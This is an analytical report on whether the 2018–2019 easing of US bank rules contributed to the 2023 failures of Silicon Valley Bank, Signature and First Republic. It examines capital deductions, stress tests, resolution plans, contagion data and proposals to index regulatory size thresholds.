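Duffie thought "insufficient capital," rather than a shortage of liquidity, brought down the banks that failed in 2023. Uninsured depositors had good reason to leave once the losses on the bonds were about as large as the owners' funds, and more liquid assets would not have changed that. His diagnosis fits Silicon Valley Bank well, but the old capital rule would have done little to fix the problem.

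At the end of 2022, the bank's parent had available-for-sale bonds that had cost $28.6 billion and were worth $26.1 billion. Under the old rules, its foreign exposure would have required it to deduct the $2.5 billion loss, or $1.9 billion after tax, from its regulatory capital. The table also deducts the loss of about $15 billion on the held-to-maturity bonds, adjusted for tax at the same rate, although no US rule required this then or requires it now.

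| Parent company, end of 2022 | Core capital, $ billion | Share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 13.7 | 12.1% |
| After losses on available-for-sale bonds (old rule) | 11.8 | 10.4% |
| After losses on held-to-maturity bonds too | about 0.7 | about 0.6% |
| Minimum plus standard buffer | about 7.9 | 7% |

Under the old rule, the parent would have had almost $4 billion more capital than required, and Quarles concluded that it would not have had to raise "a penny of capital". Deducting both kinds of loss would have left it about $7 billion short, roughly three times what it tried to raise from investors on 8 March. MUFG's *A closer look at Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), a research note from the Japanese bank's American arm, compared the held-to-maturity losses of more than $15 billion with $11.8 billion of tangible common equity.

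The old rule would not have counted the held-to-maturity losses because it, too, started from the bank's accounts. In FER's *Statement on 2023 Banking Crisis*, economists argued that capital rules should also use measures of a bank's economic condition, not only its accounting ratios. That requirement would have been new, and stricter than anything the 2018 law or the 2019 rules relaxed.

Quarles went further, arguing that the old deduction would have made the bank more fragile. If losses on available-for-sale bonds reduce a bank's capital, the bank has a reason to classify more of its bonds as held-to-maturity, which it cannot easily sell when depositors withdraw their money. In 2013, the Fed let most banks opt out of the deduction, partly to avoid this.

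His argument is reasonable but speculative. By MUFG's figures, Silicon Valley Bank's held-to-maturity bonds grew from $14 billion to $99 billion after 2019, even though it had no need to avoid the deduction, so it clearly had some other reason for choosing that label. The bank could have relabelled its remaining bonds too, which would have left it with nothing to sell on 8 March. It could also have bought shorter bonds or raised capital earlier, as the Fed's reviewers suggested.

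The deduction might also have made the announcement of 8 March less shocking. The bank lost $1.8 billion after tax on the bonds it sold that week. The old rule would already have subtracted a similar amount, $1.9 billion, from its capital, so the sale would hardly have changed its capital ratio. But investors could already see the loss on these bonds in the accounts, and the much larger loss on the bank's other bonds could still have frightened depositors.

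### Would a stress test have caught it?

Under the old rules, the Fed would have tested the bank's parent in 2020, 2021 and 2022. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the harshest scenario for 2022 assumed Treasury rates would fall and stay very low. The main scenarios for 2020 and 2021 also combined a deep recession with very low rates. Falling rates push bond prices up, so these scenarios would not have tested the bank against the rising rates that hurt it.

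A stress test with rising rates would have helped only partly, because the held-to-maturity bonds would still have been valued at cost. The Roosevelt Institute argued that the capital buffer based on these tests would have forced the bank to hold more capital. But the bank's core capital ratio was 10.4% and the basic minimum was 4.5%, so the buffer would have had to exceed 5.9%, compared with the standard 2.5%, to require any change.

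The bank's own stress tests were a more promising way to find the problem. The old rules would have required scenarios based on its particular weaknesses, and the Fed's reviewers thought this might have helped the bank identify those weaknesses. But its managers were more worried about falling rates than rising ones, so they would probably have designed scenarios around falling rates unless examiners had insisted on others.

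### Would a living will have eased the sale?

The FDIC closed a deal to sell the bank to First Citizens Bank on 26 March 2023, sixteen days after the failure. A sale over the first weekend might have protected uninsured depositors without the government's emergency guarantee. The Roosevelt Institute blamed the lack of earlier resolution plans, since the bank filed its first in December 2022, which left the FDIC little time to learn how to wind it up.

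The 2018 law and the 2019 rules removed only the requirement for a resolution plan from the holding company. The bank filed its December 2022 plan under the FDIC's separate rule for insured banks. That plan was more useful for a sale, because the bank held more than 98% of the group's assets and the FDIC was the seller. The Roosevelt Institute's better point is that the FDIC also eased its own rule in 2019 for banks with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, just as Silicon Valley Bank was growing through that range.

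Earlier plans could have given the FDIC a list of the bank's businesses and possible buyers. The plan it did receive used data from the end of 2021, before most of the bond losses. *Biden Regulatory Rollback Would Not Prevent Another SVB*, from the centre-right American Action Forum, questions whether living wills would have helped and describes little disorder in the winding up, apart from the FDIC's slowness in finding a buyer. A good plan should reduce that delay. But any buyer would still have had to value about $15 billion of hidden losses and a customer base that was leaving, and a better plan would not have solved either problem.

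### Would the bank have changed course earlier?

The strongest argument that the older rules would have led to an earlier correction is that the bank could not have rewritten the old liquidity ratio the way it rewrote its internal stress tests. Senator Jack Reed said of the stress tests at a hearing, according to Reorg (2023), "it failed the test, then it rewrote the test and passed the test." The bank would also have had to publish the full ratio every quarter, so investors might have seen a figure as low as 73% for September 2022, almost six months before the run.

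If the expected outflow in September was about the same as in the following months, the bank was then about $23 billion short. In the best case, it would have kept that amount in cash from the start instead of buying long-dated bonds. Its held-to-maturity bonds lost about 16.5% of their value, so it would have avoided nearly $4 billion of the $15 billion loss. After deducting the rest of the loss, it would have had more than $4 billion of equity instead of $0.5 billion. That is still thin for a bank with $209 billion in assets, but depositors would have had less reason to panic and investors more reason to buy new shares.

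The bank had cheaper ways to comply, though, and its record suggests it would have used them. Its managers cared about short-term profits, and cash earned almost nothing in 2020 and 2021. Long-dated Treasuries would have satisfied the rule and earned more. The problem would therefore have been corrected earlier only if someone had noticed the interest rate risk, which the liquidity ratio did not measure.

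Supervisors had already found serious weaknesses in the bank's liquidity planning, so Russo argued that they would have learned nothing new from a ratio. But they then spent months gathering evidence and seeking agreement before they downgraded the bank. Examiners need much less agreement among themselves to say that a bank has broken a rule by falling below a legal minimum. If the bank had met the ratio by buying Treasuries, however, they would have had no breach to report.

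Some people who have favoured strict rules doubt that the changes mattered. Daniel Tarullo, who led the Fed's work on regulation under President Obama, said reversing them would not have prevented the collapse, according to the American Action Forum. Barney Frank, the former congressman behind the Dodd-Frank Act, said they "had no impact", though he had been a director of Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend. In *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway* (Schroeder, 2026), Michelle Bowman blames supervision and the bank's management, and does not mention the rules.

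Others have overstated the official reviews in both directions. Quarles read the reviewers' "may not have prevented" as a polite way of writing "would not have prevented", but the reviewers left the possibility open. The February 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee lists the inspector general among those who blamed the 2019 rules. *Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2023), by Davis Polk, a law firm that advises banks, reads the inspector general's review more narrowly, as finding that tailoring reduced the intensity of supervision only while the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets.

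Under the old rules, by the time the bank passed $100 billion in assets around the end of 2020, it would have had two years of capital plans, a Fed-run stress test and a specialist team of examiners. It bought most of its long-dated bonds in 2021. Early that year, an examiner who already knew the bank well could have asked what would happen to such bonds if interest rates rose by three percentage points, and the bank could still have bought shorter-dated ones.

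## Did the size tiers let risk build up across the banking system?

The size tiers probably did little to create the risk that came to light in March 2023, but they encouraged officials to judge that risk one bank at a time. Rising interest rates cut the value of assets at banks of every size, and the banks that failed differed mainly in having large uninsured depositors. The enhanced prudential standards had hardly ever covered two of the three biggest banks that failed that spring. Even so, the government treated the failure of two mid-sized banks as a threat to the whole system, a threat that supporters of the lighter rules had thought unlikely.

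### The decision of 12 March

The lighter rules for mid-sized banks were based on the assumption that if a single one failed, the FDIC would close it, uninsured depositors might lose some money, and other banks would carry on. On Sunday 12 March 2023, two days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the government decided not to rely on that assumption.

Since 1991, the FDIC has had to handle each failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, even if uninsured depositors lose money. Congress wrote this rule because regulators had kept many troubled banks open in the 1980s, often increasing the eventual losses. The systemic risk exception lets the government set the rule aside. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026), two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Fed's must first recommend this in writing. The Treasury Secretary, after consulting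 the president, must then find that the cheapest course would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. Banks must repay any resulting loss to the fund.

Both boards voted unanimously for the exception. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen approved it for Silicon Valley Bank and for Signature Bank, a New York bank with $110 billion in assets that the state regulator had closed that Sunday. Depositors at both banks could withdraw all their money on Monday, but shareholders and bondholders were not protected. The agencies promised in a joint statement that taxpayers would bear none of the losses (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Treasury, Fed, and FDIC Issue Joint Statement*, 2023).

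Before 2023, the government had invoked the systemic risk exception five times, all during the 2008–2009 crisis, to support three of the country's four largest banks and two crisis programmes. None of those cases involved a bank that the FDIC had already closed, so the first failed banks to benefit were Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, two mid-sized banks that few people had thought too big to fail.

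The Fed also opened the Bank Term Funding Program, which lent to banks for up to a year and accepted government bonds as collateral at face value instead of market price. The invented bank, whose $50 million of bonds would sell for only $42 million, could have borrowed $50 million against them. With that loan and its $10 million of cash, it could have covered the $52 million of withdrawals without selling any bonds. It would still have had to pay market interest on money it had invested at 2%, so it would have taken its loss gradually instead of all at once.

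The latest estimate of the exception's cost to the insurance fund is $16.7 billion as of September 2025, according to the FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection* (2025). The Congressional Research Service still used that figure in July 2026. It covers only the cost of protecting uninsured depositors at the two banks. The FDIC is recovering the money from about 110 banking groups that each had more than $5 billion in uninsured deposits, and had collected $14.7 billion by the end of 2025, according to Gentry's *Fourth Quarter 2025 CFO Report to the Board* (2025).

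That estimate may fall because it is based on the FDIC losing the $1.71 billion claim by creditors of Silicon Valley Bank's parent, and the judge in the case Williams reported let the FDIC keep the money. If the ruling survives any appeal, the cost will drop to about $15 billion and the FDIC will take the difference off the banks' future insurance bills.

The two banks had $231.1 billion of uninsured deposits at the end of 2022, so the loss was about 7 cents per dollar. Without the guarantee, most depositors would probably have recovered most of their money eventually, though a hurried liquidation could have increased their losses. Officials worried more about the delay than about the final loss, because some companies needed their deposits within days to make payroll.

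People still disagree about whether the guarantee was necessary. *FDIC scrutinised over move to cover all SVB deposits* (Alexander, 2023) reports that an advisory panel questioned whether the guarantee was needed to stop the contagion. The Congressional Research Service thinks other banks might have coped with the withdrawals on their own, but also that a financial crisis can cost far more than the guarantee did. It adds that large depositors now have less reason to check whether their bank is sound.

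### Runs at 22 banks

The best evidence on how far the panic spread comes from confidential records of payments between banks. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) counts a bank as having suffered a run if its net outflows on any day from 9 to 14 March were more than five standard deviations above its own usual level. Of the 663 banks that sent enough payments to study, 22 suffered a run, and some lost the equivalent of 10% of their assets in a day.

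On Friday 10 March, large depositors began leaving other banks, mostly in the hours after the FDIC announced that Silicon Valley Bank had failed. Silicon Valley Bank held less than 1% of the industry's assets, so this is strong evidence against the premise behind the tiers, that a bank of its size could fail without endangering others. The deposit guarantee did not calm depositors at once, and 19 banks suffered a run on the Monday after it. This was probably in part because the guarantee formally covered only two banks.

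Only Silicon Valley Bank and Signature failed that month. The other banks that had runs replaced the lost deposits by borrowing, mainly from the Federal Home Loan Banks, a group of government-sponsored lenders, rather than selling their bonds at a loss. Liquidity rules, by contrast, treat such bonds as assets that banks can sell in a run.

Much of the money went to banks with more than $250 billion in assets. Caglio, Dlugosz and Rezende (2024) found in *Flight to Safety in the Regional Bank Stress of 2023* that large banks gained deposits faster than others without raising the interest they paid, even after allowing for bond losses and uninsured funding. Depositors seem to have chosen these banks for their size. They may have trusted the stricter rules for big banks or expected the government to rescue a very large bank, but deposit data cannot separate these motives.

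### Signature and First Republic

First Republic, a San Francisco bank that had lent heavily to wealthy homebuyers at low interest rates, lasted longer than Signature. On 16 March, eleven banks deposited $30 billion with it, which regulators called "most welcome" in an FDIC (2023) statement. But customers kept withdrawing their money, and on 1 May regulators closed the bank and sold it to JPMorgan Chase. JPMorgan took on all of its deposits, so the government did not need the systemic risk exception. The banks that failed in 2023 held a total of $552.5 billion in assets, compared with $371.9 billion for those that failed in 2008, according to FDIC statistics, though the industry had grown in between.

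American Banker's *FDIC* gives the deposit figures in this table, which come from a staff study that the agency published in May 2026:

| | Silicon Valley Bank | Signature | First Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets at the end of 2022, $ billion | 209 | 110 | 213 |
| Uninsured share of deposits, % | 94 | 76 | 74 |
| Share of deposits held by the top 0.5% of depositors, % | 39 | 62 | 50 |
| Holding company | Yes | No | No |
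| Main federal supervisor | Fed | FDIC | FDIC |
| Closed in 2023 | 10 March | 12 March | 1 May |

Signature and First Republic were exempt from almost all of the enhanced prudential standards because they had no holding companies, and Section 165 of the Dodd-Frank Act mostly covers companies that own banks. The Fed-run stress tests, capital plans and internal liquidity tests therefore never applied to them, before 2018 or after. The milder liquidity coverage ratio also applied only to holding companies.

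The one exception was the company-run stress test, which Dodd-Frank required of every financial company with more than $10 billion in assets, including banks without a parent company. The 2018 law raised that threshold to $250 billion. Both banks also had to meet the ordinary capital rules and answer to FDIC examiners.

About 60% of the three banks' combined assets, $323 billion out of $532 billion, belonged to banks that the 2018 law and the 2019 rules barely affected. Most of this gap in the rules dates from 2010, when Congress applied the stricter standards to bank holding companies rather than to all large banks. First Republic had no holding company, so it faced lighter rules than a Category IV group half its size.

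### Why modest banks can be dangerous together

Suppose twenty banks with $100 billion in assets each have a 5% chance of getting into serious trouble in any year. If their troubles are unrelated, because one lends to farmers and another to hotels, the chance that five or more get into trouble in the same year is about 0.3%. If they all hold the same long-dated bonds, a sharp rise in interest rates hits every one of them, and there is a 5% chance that all twenty, with $2 trillion in total, get into trouble in the same year. An examiner looking at any one bank would find the same 5% risk in both cases.

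The five measures in the 2019 rules describe one bank at a time. Total assets or short-term wholesale funding can show that a bank is big or fragile, but not that other banks hold the same bonds. Holding the same bonds also helps panic spread between banks. When Silicon Valley Bank announced its losses, finance directors whose companies used other banks had reason to ask what those banks' bonds were worth.

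### How many banks shared the exposure?

In *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023*, Jiang, Matvos and colleagues (2023) estimated the shared loss from public data. They used insured banks' reports for early 2022, which group loans and bonds by when they fall due, from within three months to more than fifteen years. They marked down each group by the fall in the market price of Treasury bonds of similar maturity over the following year, with an adjustment for mortgages. For example, Treasury bonds of 10 to 20 years lost about 25%, so $10 million of other bonds with that maturity would count as $7.5 million. The method covered 72% of the industry's $24 trillion in assets and left the rest at book value.

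The average bank's assets had lost 10% of their value. Losses across the industry totaled $2.2 trillion, almost as much as all the capital it had before rates rose. Losses were 7.4% at globally important banks and 10% at other large banks. About 500 banks had lost proportionately more than Silicon Valley Bank and one in ten had less capital, but only 1% relied more heavily on uninsured funding.

The researchers next asked whether each bank could still cover its insured deposits if some uninsured depositors left and the bank had to sell assets at market prices:

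| Share of uninsured deposits withdrawn | Banks that fall short | Their combined assets |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66 | about $210 billion |
| 30% | 106 | $250 billion |
| 50% | 186 | about $300 billion |
| 100% | 1,619 | $4.9 trillion |

Before rates rose, no bank would have fallen short even if every uninsured depositor had left. The ten largest of the 1,619 banks range from some with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets to one with more than $1 trillion, so the exposure reached well beyond the mid-sized tier. The researchers wrote that they could not estimate how likely a run was at any of these banks, and that only a few had failed by early 2024.

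In this test, a bank falls short only when its insured depositors would lose money, so uninsured customers who stay act as a cushion. Silicon Valley Bank would have passed with half of its uninsured deposits gone, because those deposits funded 78% of its assets and insured deposits only about 6%. Even if its assets had lost a fifth of their value, it could have paid out half of the uninsured money and still had several times what it owed to insured customers. The figure of 1,619 assumes that every uninsured depositor leaves. In that case, the test compares a bank's assets at market prices with its total deposits, so the mix of insured and uninsured deposits does not affect the figure.

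Another test in the same study fits March 2023 better and measures when selling assets at a loss to pay depositors would use up a bank's reported capital. Silicon Valley Bank reaches that point when 50% of its uninsured depositors leave, and First Republic at 70%. Depending on the size of the run, from dozens to more than a hundred banks would fail this test, with combined assets of up to $1.4 trillion.

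The tests ignore the benefit a bank gets from cheap deposits when rates rise, so they overstate how many banks could not survive. In the study's example, a bank has $10 billion in cash, $90 billion in bonds that pay 3% forever, and $90 billion in deposits that cost it 3%. When the market rate rises to 4%, the bonds fall to $67.5 billion. If every depositor stays, the bank is no worse off, because paying 3% on deposits when others pay 4% saves it as much as it lost on the bonds. But if $80 billion of the deposits are uninsured and more than half of that money leaves, the bank loses too much of this saving and becomes insolvent.

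The loss estimate is also uncertain, but it was still more than $1 trillion when the researchers allowed for homeowners repaying their mortgages early. Hedges would not change it much, since interest rate swaps protected only about 6% of the industry's assets.

### The cases that don't fit

Silicon Valley Bank was the only Category IV bank that failed. The others had the same lighter rules and faced the same rise in interest rates, which weakens the case for blaming the category. But they also received help that came too late for Silicon Valley Bank, including emergency loans and a signal that the government would protect depositors, so their survival does not prove that they were safe. Still, Cipriani and colleagues found that many banks avoided runs despite having weaker balance sheets than the banks that suffered them, and that publicly traded banks were more likely to suffer runs.

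The three failed banks had unusual customer bases. At Signature, 0.5% of depositors held 62% of deposits. Large uninsured depositors left fastest, while insured retail customers mostly stayed, according to the FDIC's *Study focuses on depositor flight at Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank* (2026).

Silvergate, which announced on 8 March that it would wind down, was far smaller, with roughly $11 billion in assets, and its customers were cryptocurrency firms. It was well below the $50 billion threshold Congress set in 2010, so the enhanced standards would not have covered it under either the old rules or the new ones. Its closure still added to the alarm that week, since trouble at a small bank can frighten the customers of other banks that seem similar.

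Credit Suisse was on the list of globally important banks, which face the strictest international rules, though its main supervisors were Swiss regulators, not the Fed. It reported capital and liquidity ratios well above the minimum. After years of scandals and losses, customers still withdrew their money, and on 19 March 2023 the Swiss government arranged its sale to its rival UBS. The case is good evidence that strict rules don't save a bank that customers no longer trust, but it is of little use for judging shared exposures, because bond losses were not the bank's main problem.

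### Did the tiers cause the build-up, hide it, or make no difference?

The evidence that the tiers caused the build-up is weak. If lighter rules had pushed banks into long-dated assets, the banks under the strictest rules should have largely escaped the losses, but they still had losses of 7.4%. Other large banks had losses of 10%, and the gap may be partly due to regulation. It may also reflect the different businesses of the largest banks, and the 10% group includes banks of many sizes, not only mid-sized ones. The rules that applied to every tier, such as the zero risk weight for government bonds and the held-to-maturity label, seem more likely causes than the rules that differed. A more direct test would compare what banks just above and just below $250 billion in assets bought with their new deposits in 2020 and 2021.

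American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* argues that inflation and the Fed's own rate rises caused what the Fed's 2023 review blamed on the 2018 law. Higher rates explain the losses well, since banks of every size had them, but they don't explain why only some banks failed. Banks still had $306.1 billion in unrealised losses on securities at the end of 2025, according to the FDIC's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Quarterly Banking Profile*, and nothing like March 2023 had happened again. Losses became dangerous at banks that got most of their money from a few large uninsured depositors, and such banks could have arisen under the old tiers too. Those conditions may be returning. The St. Louis Fed's *Banking Analytics* reports that the uninsured share of deposits fell to 40.7% in mid-2024 and has risen since, mostly at the largest banks.

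The size tiers partly hid the risk, since most Category IV banks published no liquidity coverage ratio. The Fed's review also faulted its supervisors for failing to anticipate the systemic threat, according to *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank* (Zahn, 2023). Supervisors who expect the failure of a mid-sized bank to have only local effects have little reason to ask how many such banks could get into trouble at the same time.

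But the losses were visible in public data. Banks in every tier reported the market value of their bonds, and Jiang and colleagues used public reports and market prices to estimate the losses. They released the first version of their estimate on 13 March 2023, three days after Silicon Valley Bank failed. The Fed could have done the same calculation in the autumn of 2022, and nothing in the 2018 law or the 2019 rules prevented it. Outsiders could not see how few customers held the deposits, and neither the 2019 rules nor the ones they replaced required banks of any size to publish that.

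## Should tier boundaries be fixed sums, indexed sums or measures of risk?

A fixed threshold becomes a little stricter every year, because inflation and economic growth push banks over it even when their business has not changed. Indexing the threshold to the economy solves that problem but does not identify fragile banks. At the start of December 2026, the Fed was considering higher thresholds but had not published a formal proposal. Those thresholds would have delayed the stricter rules for Silicon Valley Bank. Measures of risk, such as the share of uninsured deposits, would have singled the bank out in 2021. Banks can manipulate these measures, so they work better alongside a size threshold than in place of one.

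### How banks respond to a fixed threshold

Suppose a bank had $75 billion in assets in 2019 and has grown as fast as the US economy since then. Nominal GDP, which includes inflation, rose 41.8% between the Fed's last update of its thresholds and early 2026, according to Risk.net's *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*. The bank now has $106 billion in assets. Its business and its share of the economy have not changed, but it has crossed $100 billion and must meet the Category IV rules.

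In January, Bowman (2026) used this argument in *Modernizing supervision and regulation* to propose tying thresholds to nominal GDP. She gave Congress an example in June. The Fed's limits on loans to a bank's own directors have not changed for decades, and she said they now discourage local business leaders from joining small banks' boards.

Banks say that passing the $100 billion asset threshold costs them up to tens of millions of dollars a year in staff and systems, according to Securities Times' *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a Reuters report. Suppose the cost is $50 million a year and a bank earns 1% on its assets before that cost. At $99 billion it earns $990 million. Above the threshold it needs $104 billion to earn the same amount, so it has good reason either to stop at $99 billion or to grow well past $104 billion in one step.

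Banks appear to limit their growth to stay below regulatory size thresholds. *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act Size Thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) studied banks near the Act's thresholds of $10 billion and $50 billion. After the Act, banks just below the thresholds grew more slowly and charged higher interest on loans, so their borrowers bore part of the cost. Because the study compares behaviour before and after the law, it is better evidence than a count of banks on either side of a threshold.

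*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) uses the same behaviour to estimate what the rules cost. Without a threshold, the number of banks should fall smoothly as size increases. If banks bunch just below a threshold and few are just above it, the size of the bunch shows how much growth they will give up to avoid the rules. The estimated cost of the Dodd-Frank rules was substantial but well below what banks had reported, which is a reason to be cautious about the "tens of millions". Neither study establishes how banks behave near $100 billion, where there are too few to measure a bunch reliably.

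Some banks cross a threshold by buying another bank. New York Community Bancorp, now called Flagstar, passed $100 billion when it bought much of Signature from the FDIC in March 2023. In January 2024 it cut its dividend, partly to build up the capital its new tier required, and its shares lost more than a third of their value in a day. Opponents of fixed thresholds can cite this episode as a harm of crossing one, but the bank also set aside far more money for losses on property loans, so the stricter tier may have exposed an existing problem sooner.

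Bankers also argue that thresholds discourage mergers. According to Securities Times, banks with $50 billion to $700 billion in assets announced only 33 takeovers of other lenders in ten years, seven of them in 2025. One of the seven, the $10.9 billion purchase of Comerica, took Fifth Third past $250 billion in assets. The low total fits the bankers' argument, but the 2025 count was more than twice the yearly average, so mergers had picked up before the Fed changed any threshold.

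### How capital policy swung after 2023

After the failures, regulators tried to narrow the differences between tiers. In July 2023 the three federal banking agencies proposed applying stricter capital rules, based on the international Basel III standards, to all banks with $100 billion or more in assets. Mid-sized banks would also have had to deduct unrealised losses on available-for-sale bonds from their capital, which they could avoid under the 2019 rules.

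Large banks lobbied hard against the plan, saying that capital requirements were already too high and that some of the money would do more good as loans. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, outlined a weaker version that would have exempted banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets from everything except the deduction for unrealised losses. The agencies never finished it, and Donald Trump's election ended the effort, according to Kitco's *US banks expect victory in capital requirements as Trump regulators revamp rules* (2025). Reuters' *US Fed floats plan with smaller capital hikes for big banks* (2025) reported that a year later the Fed was showing other regulators a much milder plan.

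| Date | Plan | Expected change in capital requirements |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Stricter rules for all banks with $100 billion or more | Up 16% across the affected companies, and 19% for the largest |
| September 2024 | Weaker version, mostly for the largest banks | Up 9% for globally important banks |
| October 2025 | Outline shown to other regulators | Up about 3% to 7% for most big banks |
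| March 2026 | Replacement proposals | Down 4.3% for the banks owned by Category III and IV companies; down 7.1% for banks below $100 billion |

The 16% and 9% figures come from EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The March 2026 figures come from *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026), an article in an investment newsletter. The estimates use slightly different measures of capital and cover different groups of banks, so they indicate the direction of policy more reliably than the size of the change.

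The March 2026 package could free billions of dollars for lending, share buybacks and dividends, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules* (2026). Mendez (2026), in *New capital proposals set the banking industry on a dangerous course*, warned of echoes of past turmoil in credit markets. The Fed is due to vote on the final rules on 10 December 2026.

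Regulators kept the deduction for unrealised losses through each change of direction. Under the March 2026 proposal, Gayed writes, Category III and IV banks would start phasing it in from January 2027. Regulators from both parties therefore accepted that the 2019 exemption was a mistake, or at least not worth defending. But the deduction would have made little difference to Silicon Valley Bank, because it excludes losses on bonds labelled held to maturity.

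The Fed is also preparing a change that addresses Silicon Valley Bank's problems more directly. Bowman told Congress in June that the Fed was working to have its liquidity rules count collateral that banks pledge at the discount window. Duffie recommended something similar, and the change would reward a kind of preparation that the bank neglected.

### The plan to raise the thresholds

Bowman announced in January 2026 that the Fed would reconsider its thresholds. On the same day, two Republican leaders in the House, French Hill and Andy Barr, put forward a bill to index asset thresholds to nominal GDP, according to Banking Dive. In September, Reuters reported some of the figures under discussion, which Securities Times relayed:

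| Current threshold | What starts there | Reported new threshold | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Fed-run stress tests | None | Congress |
| $100 billion | Capital planning, liquidity and reporting duties that the Fed added | About $150 billion | Fed |
| $250 billion | Enhanced prudential standards that apply automatically | None | Congress |
| $700 billion | The strictest rules for banks that are not globally important | About $960 billion | Fed |

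On 1 December, according to EconoTimes, Bowman testified that the Fed was developing a proposal to adjust the fixed-dollar thresholds in its own regulations every five years. She gave no new figures for the large-bank tiers. The plan covers only rules that the Fed issues alone. The Fed shares the capital rules and the liquidity coverage ratio with two other agencies, so it may need their agreement to change all the thresholds that matter to a large bank.

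The reported figures don't come from a single index, since the upper threshold rises 37%, from $700 billion to $960 billion, and the lower one rises 50%, from $100 billion to $150 billion. If the Fed raised the lower threshold by 37% as well, it would be $137 billion, and a bank with $140 billion would stay in the stricter tier. The gap may be only rounding, but even then officials still have choices to make after they agree to index.

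The starting year matters even more. Nominal GDP roughly doubled between 2010 and 2025. If Congress had indexed its original $50 billion threshold from 2010, the threshold would now be about $100 billion, the level that banks call out of date. Indexing from 2019 uses the thresholds as raised in 2018 as the baseline and adds another 40% or so.

Without an index, officials can raise a limit faster than an index would. In September 2026 regulators doubled the size limit for banks that qualify for an examination every 18 months instead of every year, from $3 billion to $6 billion, according to Securities Times' *美联储重大宣布，华尔街迎“利好”* (2026). The 2018 law had already raised that limit from $1 billion, so it has grown sixfold in eight years, while the economy has grown by about half. A fixed formula would have raised it much less, so people who favour strict rules also have a reason to support indexing.

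Adjusting a threshold only every five years gives banks just below it an incentive to delay growth until the next adjustment. If nominal GDP grows 5% a year, a $100 billion threshold would jump to about $128 billion after five years. A bank with $99 billion in the fourth year could stop growing for a year and then resume under the higher threshold. Annual adjustments would remove most of this incentive, as would a sliding scale in which the required liquidity ratio rose gradually from zero at $100 billion to 100% at $250 billion.

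### Who would gain?

U.S. Bancorp, Capital One, PNC and Truist, the banks closest to $700 billion, would gain the most room to grow. Western Alliance and Zions could pass $100 billion without taking on all the current duties. Pinnacle and one or two others between $100 billion and $150 billion might drop some duties they already have. Walker (2026), in *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks*, named American Express and Deutsche Bank's US arm among the biggest winners if all the thresholds followed economic growth.

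Supporters say higher thresholds would let banks judge a merger on its merits. James Stevens, a lawyer at Troutman Pepper Locke, expects the change to lead regional banks to go ahead with deals they have been putting off. A banking executive told Reuters that a higher top threshold would help large regional banks compete with the four biggest consumer banks. U.S. Bancorp pointed to seven years of economic growth since the Fed set the current thresholds.

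Critics of consolidation say that mergers reduce competition, worsen service and increase risk to the financial system. The events of 2023 give some support to the last point. Two banks with $70 billion each in assets could merge and remain below the reported threshold, but the $140 billion bank they formed would be larger than Signature, whose failure the government treated as a systemic threat. Appel (2026), in *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory tailoring failed*, blames decisions by the Fed's own board for the conditions that led to Silicon Valley Bank's failure.

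Supporters are right that a bank that grows only as fast as the economy should not have to meet new rules every few years. That is a reason to raise the thresholds in line with the economy, but it is not evidence that the 2019 levels were safe.

### The three failed banks under the reported thresholds

The table sorts the three large banks that failed in 2023 by total assets alone. The last column scales each bank to the same share of the economy it had at the end of 2022, given that about half of the 41.8% growth had happened by then.

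| | Assets at end of 2022, $ billion | Current thresholds | Reported thresholds | Equivalent size in early 2026, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 110 | $100–250 billion tier | Below the $150 billion threshold | About 130 |
| Silicon Valley Bank's parent | 212 | $100–250 billion tier | No change | About 250 |
| First Republic | 213 | $100–250 billion tier | No change | About 250 |

Only Signature would change tier. That would have made little difference, because Signature had no holding company and was already exempt from most of the enhanced standards. Applying a 2026 threshold to a 2022 balance sheet is also somewhat unfair. If the Fed had indexed the $100 billion threshold every year from 2019, it would have been about $120 billion when Signature failed. With a five-year cycle, it would still have been $100 billion.

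The last column shows how much a fixed threshold tightens over time. A bank with the same share of the economy as Silicon Valley Bank's parent would now be on the edge of Category III, which has stricter rules. If Congress and the Fed also indexed the $250 billion threshold, to about $355 billion, that bank would stay in Category IV.

Size thresholds also determine when the rules begin. The quarterly accounts of Silicon Valley Bank's parent show that its four-quarter average assets passed $150 billion about six months after they passed $100 billion. With a $150 billion threshold, the internal liquidity tests that it began failing in July 2022 would have started around January 2023, two months before the run. Also raising the threshold for the Fed's large-bank supervisory group would have repeated the delay that the 2023 reviewers criticised.

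### What would measures of risk have shown in 2021?

Bowman asked in January whether asset size alone is the best basis for a threshold, and suggested that regulators might consider a bank's business model and risk profile. The 2019 rules already use some measures other than size. None of these would have picked out Silicon Valley Bank, but three other measures might have.

Growth would have given the earliest warning. The assets of Silicon Valley Bank's parent roughly doubled in the two years to the end of 2020, before it bought most of its long-dated bonds. The Government Accountability Office found that its assets grew 198% from 2019 to 2021 and Signature's grew 134%, compared with a median of 33% for 19 similar banks. A rule that moved banks to a stricter tier when their assets doubled in two years would have covered both but missed First Republic, which grew by a little over half.

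Banks would need to stay in the stricter tier for several years after their growth ends. Silicon Valley Bank barely grew in 2022 and Signature shrank, so a test based on the latest year's growth would have released both banks from the tier just as interest rates were rising.

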